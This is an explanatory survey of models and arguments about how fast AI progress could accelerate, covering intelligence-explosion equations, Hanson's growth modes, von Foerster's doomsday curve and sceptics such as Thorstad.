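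Christiano later proposed a more direct measure, the amount AI earns per year before growth becomes explosive. If takeoff is slow, he expects tens of trillions of dollars. If it is fast, the figure should be smaller, and he suggested anything from $10 million, for ten people in a basement, up to $10 trillion. If someone spreads their probability evenly across the six factors of ten in that range, a third of it is ruled out once AI earns $1 billion a year, which was his guess for 2023. Reaching $1 billion is therefore 1.5 times as likely under slow takeoff as under fast takeoff. By the same arithmetic, $20 billion favours slow takeoff by a factor of 2.2, and $100 billion by a factor of three.

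Steven Byrnes rejected the procedure, saying that his belief in a fast takeoff from a new kind of AI implies nothing about the revenue of today's software, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. He added that translation alone is a $60 billion industry, so hardly anyone should have doubted that ordinary AI could earn $1 billion. Christiano replied that a belief about takeoff speed is partly a belief about what earlier AI won't do. He counted it as a slow takeoff if ordinary AI transforms the world first, whatever comes afterwards. He asked where Byrnes expected ordinary AI to level off, and why $1 trillion should be possible but not $10 trillion. Byrnes suggested a plateau with effects comparable to those of the internet or the printing press.

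Byrnes is right that Christiano made up the range, so the factor of 2.2 deserves little weight. But Christiano's question is fair, and it becomes harder for the other side to answer as revenue grows. Christiano also concedes that, until the very end, evidence of this kind can only favour slow takeoff. Similarly, each day the world survives slightly favours someone who predicted it would end on a specific later date over someone who predicted it would end at a random time before then.

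### A model of research that feeds on itself

Neither test explains why the steps should come faster. For that, Davidson and others borrow from economics. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces several recent models to an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of change of A = d × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and d is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, which allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, an effect economists call stepping on toes. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) is greater than zero, which allows for ideas getting harder to find once people have used up the easy ones. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays fixed, technology's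 percentage growth rate halves by the time A quadruples.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth is always slower than exponential. Jones argued that real technology grew exponentially because better technology had supported an exponentially growing population, which kept supplying more researchers.

With AI, the researchers can multiply much faster than people do. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power that runs AI researchers. If A doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers. That makes L = C × A, and Jones's equation becomes

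rate of change of A = d × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = d × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, d × C^λ is a constant, k, and the expression reduces to k × A^p, with a growth exponent of p = 1 + λ − β. Better software adds λ to the exponent because it supplies more researchers, and subtracts β because the remaining problems are harder.

When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When p is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the last. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and A reaches infinity at a finite date in the equation. The condition p > 1 is equivalent to λ/β > 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) calls this ratio r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. When r is above 1, doubling the workforce raises efficiency enough to more than double the workforce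 again.

Small differences in r can determine whether growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so that r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. Each doubling then takes 93 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes three months, the tenth takes seven weeks, and any number of doublings takes less than four years in total. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and the tenth doubling takes more than seven months.

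Research also needs experiments, which need chips. AI researchers add labour but no computing power, so Forethought multiplies λ by labour's share of the research input. If that share were 0.6, the r of 1.2 in the example would drop to 0.72, and growth would slow instead of accelerating. Much of the disagreement over whether a software intelligence explosion is possible is about this compute bottleneck.

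### Software, chips and factories

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider two feedback loops that are slower than AI improving its own software. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more of them. They expect companies to automate software research first, since it is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect the training data themselves. They expect chip research to follow, partly because its experts pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, and chip factories to come last because they need good robots.

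If software alone can't sustain accelerating progress, software and chip design together might, and if they can't, adding factories might. This gives three possible explosions. The last two columns give the paper's very rough estimates of how likely progress is to accelerate and how far it could go. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

| Explosion | Work that AI does | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
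|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| AI technology | AI research and chip research | Producing a stock of new chips: many months | 75% | 18 factors of ten |
| Full stack | All of that, plus building and running chip factories | Building a factory: years | 90% | 23 factors of ten |

The explosion that would start most slowly is therefore the most likely to happen. Historically, each doubling of chip research effort has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. That is far above the break-even point of one, though Davidson and colleagues expect less from extra thinking alone, and less still as chips approach physical limits. In factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so if they also improve robot design at all, output more than doubles. Scarce minerals could prevent this,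 but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. The percentages don't account for regulation or war.

Much of the debate about takeoff concerns the software explosion, so the other two get less attention than these odds seem to warrant. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software and chip design never accelerate by themselves. Progress continues at about its 2020 to 2024 pace until robots are building chip factories, then speeds up, eventually doubling effective compute every few months or less. In another scenario, a quick software explosion improves effective compute about a thousandfold and stalls, and the industrial explosion comes later. In the fastest scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in making chips soon enough that there is no noticeable lull.

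The type of explosion would also affect who controls it. A software explosion could happen inside one company, most likely in the United States. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and construction on a huge scale, which would involve many countries and might favour China and the Gulf states.

Davidson and colleagues think that a takeoff lasting minutes to days, which Bostrom once considered, is now very unlikely. Training a new model takes about three months, and in an earlier simulation, takeoff took months even under aggressive assumptions.

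### How fast a software explosion might be

In Forethought's simulation of the software case, Davidson and Tom Houlden start from the point when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour, but they expect software to improve less than 900 times as fast because the researchers would get in one another's way and run short of computing power for experiments. Five AI researchers surveyed about the same situation guessed that overall progress would speed up between twofold and twentyfold. For software, Davidson and Houlden chose a speedup of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

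What happens next depends on r and on how much further software can improve. One estimate puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress keeps accelerating at first. The accompanying guess is that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

| Overall AI progress, in years at the recent rate | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
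|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 | 20% | 10% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to more computing power. They hold computing power fixed, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software improvements. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get from there to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A company that began the year with AI systems as good as its best researchers would end it with systems much better than those researchers. Davidson and Houlden think thirty years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works.

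Growth in these results is less explosive than the equation implies, because the simulation makes r fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. An r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings. If software can improve by ten orders of magnitude, or about 33 doublings, progress accelerates for the first five or six doublings and then slows. In a middling case, most of the compression comes from the eightfold jump when AI takes over the research and only a little comes from runaway feedback, so even someone who doubts the feedback has reason to worry about the jump.

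Davidson and Houlden call the work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers, especially the distance to the limit, which is largely guesswork. The calculation also leaves out any pause to check that the new systems are safe.

### More researchers or better ones

In this model AI becomes more efficient but not more intelligent, so Ord suggests "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" as more accurate names. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer and would presumably do whichever helped more. But a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing.

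Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks the omission can also make an explosion look too easy. If research depends only on the total amount of labour, as in Jones's equation, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, both for students and for copies of a mediocre AI.

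He therefore separates efficiency, the output that AI gets from each unit of computing power on tasks it can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, AI systems increasingly wait for people to finish the remaining tasks. If AI could do half of the tasks at unlimited speed, people would move to the other half, and on Tadepalli's numbers research capacity would be capped at about six times what people could manage alone. With 90 percent of the tasks, the cap would be about 370 times. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both kinds of improvement bring high enough returns, so there are two versions of r, and the smaller one determines whether the acceleration continues.

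From recent data, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency figure is barely above the threshold, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore help most here. Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments could still prevent an explosion that his model allows.

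The AI Futures Project pays more attention to the quality of the researchers. In its simulation, AI first takes over coding, which lets a company set up experiments faster until it runs out of computing power to run them. After that, progress comes mainly from better research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results, which lets the company learn more with the same chips. In the fastest runs, taste improves quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no more chips and no better coding. In other runs, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence arrives only after computing power increases.

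In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of fully automated coding, and a 60 percent chance that it would follow within three. The model's own figures were 26 and 43 percent. He raised them partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making, and partly because a company with almost unlimited AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. *AI 2027* had fitted the whole transition into one year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in that scenario, later revised to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the transition would take about a year and a half. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved sharply in the other direction after an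 estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. It also cites a toy model of Davidson's in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software alone can sustain the explosion.

Runaway growth in a measure of efficiency might not mean runaway growth in intelligence. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord thinks performance could level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power. Some measures can also become infinite without intelligence doing so. If an AI system stops making mistakes on one kind of task, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, while its success rate only reaches 100 percent. Ord warns that the time horizon, which measures task length, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested.

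### How short the loop can get

Most, if not all, people who use these equations expect them to fit for a while and then fail before AI becomes infinitely capable. Ord's main contribution, in August 2026, was to show that one cause of failure is the generation time, which is how long each cycle of the loop takes.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example much like Yudkowsky's researchers who run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and each later one half as long as the last, the total is finite:

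2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The schedule becomes absurd long before the four years are up. The eleventh doubling takes 17 hours, and the twenty-first takes one minute, in which the AI would have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture them and move onto them. If no doubling could take less than three months, computers would be 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed would then increase sixteenfold every year. That growth is extremely fast, but it is still exponential, so it never becomes infinite.

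This problem doesn't appear in the usual equations because they treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain went straight back into research. Suppose p = 2, k = 1 and A starts at 1. In the continuous equation, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the gains arrive only at the end of each unit, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every step. The same is true for any formula for the gains if the generation time is fixed, because only a finite number of finite gains can occur in any finite period.

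Ord proves that a vertical asymptote, where the curve goes straight up, requires two things. Generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many trips round the loop fit into a finite period, and the gains from those trips must add up without limit. Exceeding one requirement can't make up for missing the other.

Trip times can shrink towards zero without meeting the first requirement. If successive trips take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time still grows without limit. Growth on that schedule never becomes singular, even if each trip multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, infinitely many trips fit into about a century. A singularity then follows even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to A.

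In the continuous equation, a p above 1 makes growth accelerate and reach infinity in finite time. In a real loop, it only makes growth accelerate, unless the generation time also falls towards zero fast enough, which Ord thinks is very unlikely to be achievable. Some loops already take only seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the software tools around itself, but the system would soon run out of improvements unless the underlying model changed too. Other loops take months, as with a new training method, or decades, as with a successor to today's chip-printing machines. AI may shorten all of them a great deal, but each probably has some minimum. Growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity is therefore the default for real loops, though it is only a curiosity in the continuous equations.

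Ord sketches how this might go if each trip improves AI by a constant percentage. Progress starts out exponential, at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over, the trips get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the trips can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, until AI nears some limit and levels off. An observer in the middle of the climb could easily mistake it for the start of a singularity. If AI improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, many readers of the economics-inspired papers would infer a singularity, but the curve has none if that pattern continues. Past growth can't show whether there will be a singularity, because that depends on the entire rest of the curve. Ord suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times.

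Most of these objections don't apply to Forethought's estimates, which concern years of progress packed into one year and don't require infinite growth. But in the median case software efficiency would double about every eleven days, while training a new model takes about three months. Forethought reached much the same conclusions in a variant where researchers use part of their gains to speed up training. If training stayed slow, the same average pace would require each new model to be about 256 times as efficient as the one before. Such large jumps fit poorly with the idea that people will see AI improve step by step. Ord lists larger jumps between releases among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, because they deprive society of the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems.

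In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. He thinks much depends on whether AI research mostly requires small tweaks, which models at the time might have been able to make, or rare creative ideas, which they had not yet shown they could produce. He doesn't regard slower growth as safe, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve of progress, society would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

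## Singularities that do not begin with self-improving AI

Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. To get this figure, he extended a trend that began long before AI existed. Other people have predicted a break in history from records of world population and economic output, or from the prospect of improving human brains. AI is one of several causes in some of these arguments and plays no part in others.

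### Kurzweil's smooth curve

Kurzweil argues that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so technology improves faster as it gets better. Any single technology eventually levels off. Engineers built computers from electromechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, moving on as each approached its limits. Computing power per dollar kept rising throughout. By Kurzweil's count, it doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end.

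Growth is doubly exponential when the growth rate grows exponentially. Suppose a quantity grows by 1 percent a year and that rate doubles every 25 years. After a century it is growing by 16 percent a year, and after two centuries by 256 percent. This eventually overtakes any ordinary exponential, but Ord points out that it never becomes infinite at a finite date. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil also wrote that growth would stay finite, but become so extreme that it would look like a rupture in history.

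Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. If capacity doubles once a year, replacing the billion with a million or a trillion moves the date about ten years earlier or later. The date therefore marks a threshold he chose on a smooth curve, though people would experience the pace of change as sudden.

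A forecaster can check Kurzweil's view by tracking whether the doubling time of computing power per dollar is still shrinking. If it stays constant, growth is only exponential and his later dates are too early. It is harder to predict whether cheap computing will transform society, because a price curve doesn't show what people will be able to do with the machines.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson expects the next singularity to be an abrupt change in the growth rate of the world economy. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he argues that a very few innovations have changed that rate before, including farming and whatever caused the industrial revolution. Most inventions, even famous ones, improve only a small part of a very large system. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003 despite enormous technical change, and no single technology had much visible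 effect on the figures.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a long series of estimates of world output with three periods of exponential growth, which he calls modes, and allowed the transitions between them to be gradual or sharp. For the earliest period he relied on population, which rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million during two million years of hunting and gathering. That is roughly nine doublings, or one every quarter of a million years. For comparison, he added the growth of animal brains before humans appeared.

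| What was growing | Doubling time | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Foraging economy | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If the next mode speeds up growth by as much as one of these three did, its doubling time will be the industrial mode's 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, divided by the same factor. A factor of 246 gives 1.3 weeks, and a factor of 144 gives 2.3 weeks.

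The 6.3-year doubling time is inferred, and no economist has observed world output doubling that fast. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He attributed the difference to the industrial mode still arriving, and said it would not account for most of the economy until about 2020. Growth should therefore have kept rising, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000. The IEEE Spectrum article uses the observed 15 years and speedups of 60 to 250 times. Those figures should give a next doubling time of three weeks to three months, but Hanson gives a week to a month. Starting from 19 years, the range is four weeks to almost four months.

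Hanson's conclusion still holds after that correction, but it is sensitive to how he divides up history. When he added exponentials together, he needed an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years to fit the industrial revolution. The speedups in that version imply a next doubling time of about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. Hanson prefers the model with three modes because he can't easily interpret the extra one. His preference is reasonable, but it removes the one-year and four-year estimates.

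The dates are even less certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next mode would already have arrived. If it lasted for as many as brain growth did, the next mode would arrive in the 2070s. When Hanson tested his method on data up to 1900, it estimated the industrial doubling time almost exactly but put the transition forty years too late.

A forecaster who waited for output statistics to show a change in growth would get some warning. If the next transition were as gradual, in Hanson's sense, as the industrial revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Within two more years, it might grow a millionfold. If the transition were as sharp as the one to farming, the warning would be shorter.

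Hanson also suggests that a new mode should be detectable earlier, growing at its own rate on a small scale well before it affects the total. Around 1750, the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years, while world output took about a century to double. AI revenue is an obvious candidate today. By the AI Futures Project's figures, it was doubling about every six months at the end of 2025. But Hanson warns that fast-growing sectors nearly always slow down as they reach the limits of the surrounding economy, so a forecaster who treated each one as a new mode would raise many false alarms.

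### Workers that can be copied

To speed up the entire economy, an innovation would have to affect nearly everything in it. Hanson thinks even radical nanotechnology would fall short, since it would mainly cut the cost of manufacturing capital, which made up less than a tenth of American output. Human labour accounts for a much larger share, with about two-thirds of all income in rich countries going directly to wages.

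Hanson's candidate is the brain emulation, a software copy of a particular person's brain. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to record the type and position of every part of every neuron. They would then model how each kind of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run all the models together. If the scan and models were accurate enough, the emulation would respond as the person would, even if nobody understood how the mind works.

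The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands. Hanson pictures the economy's tasks as land and the tasks best done by machines as a rising sea. The sea has so far covered a little land at a time, and machines have usually raised the value of the work left to people. Emulations would have roughly human abilities at most tasks, so they would become the better choice for many tasks at nearly the same price. Smooth technical progress could then cause a sudden economic change, because a small further fall in that price could shift all of those tasks to machines at once.

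Factories can produce machine workers faster than families can raise and educate human ones, which could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would also start falling as fast as the cost of computing, and heavier use of computers would encourage people to improve them faster. None of this requires machines that are smarter than people or that improve themselves.

Hanson guessed in 2008 that brain emulation was the most likely route to human-level machines within a century. At the time, one of the largest simulations had 8 million neurons, about a ten-thousandth as many as a human brain. Since then, language models have learned a wide range of skilled work without anyone scanning a brain, so emulations now look unlikely to come first. Hanson's reasoning about growth applies equally to any cheap, copyable worker with roughly the full range of human skills. A forecaster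 can track the price of such workers and the share of tasks they can do. For emulations, a forecaster can also track the cost of detailed brain scans and whether simulated neurons behave like real ones.

Carl Shulman replied, in a guest post included in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, that an emulation economy could also produce a hard takeoff. The first project to succeed would employ some of the world's best emulation researchers and could scan them. Their copies could then work on making emulations cheaper and faster, which would let the project run more copies at higher speeds. If each copy thought a hundred times as fast as a person, a one-month lead over a rival would give it more than eight years of thinking time. Hanson expected large efficiency gains to come easily at first and then become hard to find. The outcome would depend on whether the easy gains ran out before the leader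 got too far ahead to catch, and people disagree about much the same question for AI.

### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

In Hanson's account, growth is steady for most of history and changes in steps. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois had earlier treated it as one continuous acceleration. In 1960 they collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted a curve to them:

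population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until doomsday)^0.99

Because the exponent, 0.99, is almost 1, the population almost doubles each time the remaining years halve. The formula gives 1.9 billion people with a hundred years left and infinitely many when no time remains. The best fit for that final date was 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said that von Foerster chose Friday the 13th as a joke because it was his birthday.

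The curve had a serious idea behind it. In most animal populations, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food and space. Von Foerster argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural dangers and may grow faster as a result. The economist Michael Kremer later gave a more precise version. As Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains, an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and technology improves twice as fast. For most of history, better technology supported more people instead of making everyone richer. The growth rate of the population should therefore be proportional to its size:

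growth rate of population = constant × population

This roughly matches the record. Between 1700 and 1960, the population rose about fivefold and its growth rate about sixfold. Kremer found further support in societies that had no contact with one another. Those that started with more people went on to have faster technological change and population growth.

The doomsday formula predicted world population well for decades. The table's actual figures for 1960 to 1990 come from Kremer's data, and the last one comes from the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024).

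| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Mid-2024 | 76 | 8.2 |

In 1987, *Science* published Stuart Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter in about 1993. On November 13, 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people, and many governments were worrying about low birth rates.

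People had chosen to have fewer children. Women had an average of five in the early 1950s and two and a half by the late 2010s. Kremer's explanation is that technology eventually improved faster than population could grow, so incomes rose, and people have smaller families at high incomes. New ideas then stopped increasing the population, although a larger population still produced more of them.

The prediction's failure was visible in the growth rate much earlier than in the population. According to Our World in Data, growth peaked at 2.3 percent a year in 1963, three years after von Foerster's prediction, and has since fallen to 0.9 percent. The formula required growth of about 2.4 percent a year in the 1980s, but Kremer's figures show 1.8 percent. The total population still appeared on track thirty years after growth had peaked, because it had grown faster than the formula required in earlier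 years and took time to lose that lead.

Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the matter with him and says he was arguing, tongue in cheek, that societies adapt and regulate themselves, so past data can't reliably predict their future. He also wanted people to limit population growth before finite resources did. The 1960 proposal was to halve the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. That is close to what happened, mostly without the central control mechanism he imagined.

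The formula's excellent fit to two thousand years of data and its three decades of good predictions were thus no evidence that the curve would continue to its end. The formula also fails when run backwards, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. To judge an extrapolated singularity, a forecaster needs to know what drives the growth and to check each link in the loop separately.

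### Economic output after the population slowdown

Economic output could in principle keep accelerating even if population does not. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The model includes random shocks, so an epidemic, for example, could delay progress by centuries. On average, doubling output raised its growth rate by about 46 percent. Extended forward from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite.

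That tiny probability holds only if the model is right, and Roodman gives good reasons to doubt it. Growth was faster than the model predicted during the industrial revolution and has been slower since 1960. Hanson fitted a simpler accelerating curve to similar data and got infinite output in 2004, with an average error of 10 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for his growth modes. The growth modes fit better partly because they have more adjustable parameters. It also means little that Roodman's 2047 is close to Kurzweil's 2045, because Roodman's date marks a mathematical infinity and Kurzweil's depends on a threshold he chose.

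Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out. In one simulation, he added natural resources that economic activity uses up. Output took off as before, then fell quickly to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be much less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could speed up dramatically or collapse. He considers AI the most plausible cause of such a speedup.

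Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) explains how AI could restart the old acceleration. Alexander argues that falling population growth cancelled von Foerster's singularity because the world stopped turning extra wealth into extra people, and so into extra researchers. AI might let it turn money into researchers directly. Output would buy computers, the computers would do research, and the research would raise output. This would restore the feedback loop without higher birth rates. The process closely resembles the full-stack explosion that Davidson and colleagues describe, though Alexander reaches it from economic history rather than AI research. The quantity to watch is how much additional research another billion dollars of computing can buy.

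### Better brains and larger networks

Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay included routes to superhuman intelligence that start with people. He called this intelligence amplification and thought it might be much easier than building AI from nothing, because it begins with minds that already work. He thought it was already happening, mostly unnoticed. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good computer could get top marks on any written intelligence test that then existed.

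These routes could move at very different speeds. Genetic improvement would be slow, since a child born in 2027 would start a research career in about 2050. Forecasters would see the births decades before the discoveries. Brain implants could spread faster, but surgeons would have to test them on patients, and the patients' neurons would still run at their usual speed. Forecasters should be able to see progress in clinical trials, specifically in whether healthy people with implants think better than people with ordinary computers.

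Vinge suggested that a large network might "wake up", and this kind of singularity would give the least warning. Many networks already do things that no member could do alone, and researchers have no agreed test for when one becomes a superhuman mind. Without such a test, a forecaster could neither predict the event nor confirm that it had happened.

### AI as part of a larger change

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Brian Tomasik argues that AI is hard to separate from the technology and society around it. He points out that progress in AI depends on hardware, programming languages and networks, and overlaps with neuroscience. It also depends on how much governments spend, what armies and companies want, and how many people become engineers. His examples of transformative computer technology between 2000 and 2014 are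 drones, smartphones and social networks, in which AI was one component of a larger system.

Tomasik still expects AI to matter most in the long run and calls it the "brains of the operation", but another technology or social change might come first and deserve more attention. AI has progressed so fast since 2014 that this now looks less likely. His point about dependence has held up better. An AI company needs chips, electricity and customers, and a change in any of them can speed up or delay a takeoff.

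The transitions could therefore happen in several orders. Emulated or enhanced researchers might build superhuman AI, so that a slower singularity leads to a faster one. AI might instead come first and work out how to scan and emulate brains. Hanson's next growth mode could begin while AI systems are still no smarter than people, because there are so many of them, and economic statistics would then give some notice of superintelligence. It could also begin only after a software explosion has finished and robots have built enough factories, in which case the statistics would change too late to give any warning.

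Tomasik expects a soft takeoff, but he thinks machines would eventually think too fast for people to keep up, just as trading algorithms are already too fast for human traders. People would then have to hand control to faster emulated humans, to AI systems they trusted, or to both.

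## The case that no takeoff is coming

AI can leave people behind in any of these ways only if something speeds up and keeps speeding up. Sceptics doubt that anything will do so for long enough. Few of them think AI is useless. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that would have to come afterwards.

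Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Chalmers, for example, imagined a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Steady exponential growth may be too slow for this. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, so most versions of the claim require the growth rate to rise.

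### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad considers such growth so unusual that only strong evidence could make it credible, and he finds very little. Chalmers had argued that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people design, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries remained, and that it doesn't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Bostrom got runaway growth by supposing that AI's capacity doubled every eighteen months while people put in constant effort. But chip researchers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by increasing their effort about eighteenfold.

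This objection works well against predictions of godlike machines, but a hard takeoff doesn't require machines that powerful. If several years of progress arrived in a few months and then growth levelled off, society might still have no time to respond. Forethought's middle case looks much like this, though the size of its initial jump is a guess.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first, so the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. AI researchers might be cleverer or more numerous than human ones, but they too would be left with the harder discoveries.

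The chip figures favour the other side, because each doubling of research effort still produced roughly five doublings of output, far above break-even. For AI software, Forethought's and Tadepalli's central estimates are only a little above break-even. Thorstad is right that difficulty rises, but that alone doesn't settle whether growth slows.

He also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Nearly everyone agrees that limits exist, but they disagree about whether AI would reach them before or after becoming far more capable than people. Nobody has a good estimate of which would come first.

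Thorstad's last objection has held up worst. Computing power applied to chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding has grown exponentially, while performance has improved linearly at best. Part of this difference comes from the scales used to measure performance. A gain of 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's odds by ten, so the odds rise exponentially when the rating rises linearly. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and the time horizon has since grown that way. It is an imperfect measure, as Ord warns, and Thorstad could still ask whether a system with twice the time horizon is twice as good at designing AI, which nobody has shown.

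### Nine tenths of the work

Thorstad's remaining objection is that one bottleneck can hold up the whole process. Suppose a research project takes a hundred days, and AI learns to do ninety days' worth of the work instantly. The other ten days' worth still takes ten days, so the project runs ten times as fast. Further improving the AI at the work it already does would not shorten the project. If the AI did that work ten times as fast instead of instantly, the project would take nineteen days, a speedup of only about fivefold.

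Economists call the slow steps weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, failed. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the growth economist Charles Jones points out that an ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. But the people who use these computers are not 100 million times as productive, and the American economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

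Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti turned the idea into a model. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the gain from making some tasks infinitely productive, while the amount of other work stays fixed, is

gain in output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

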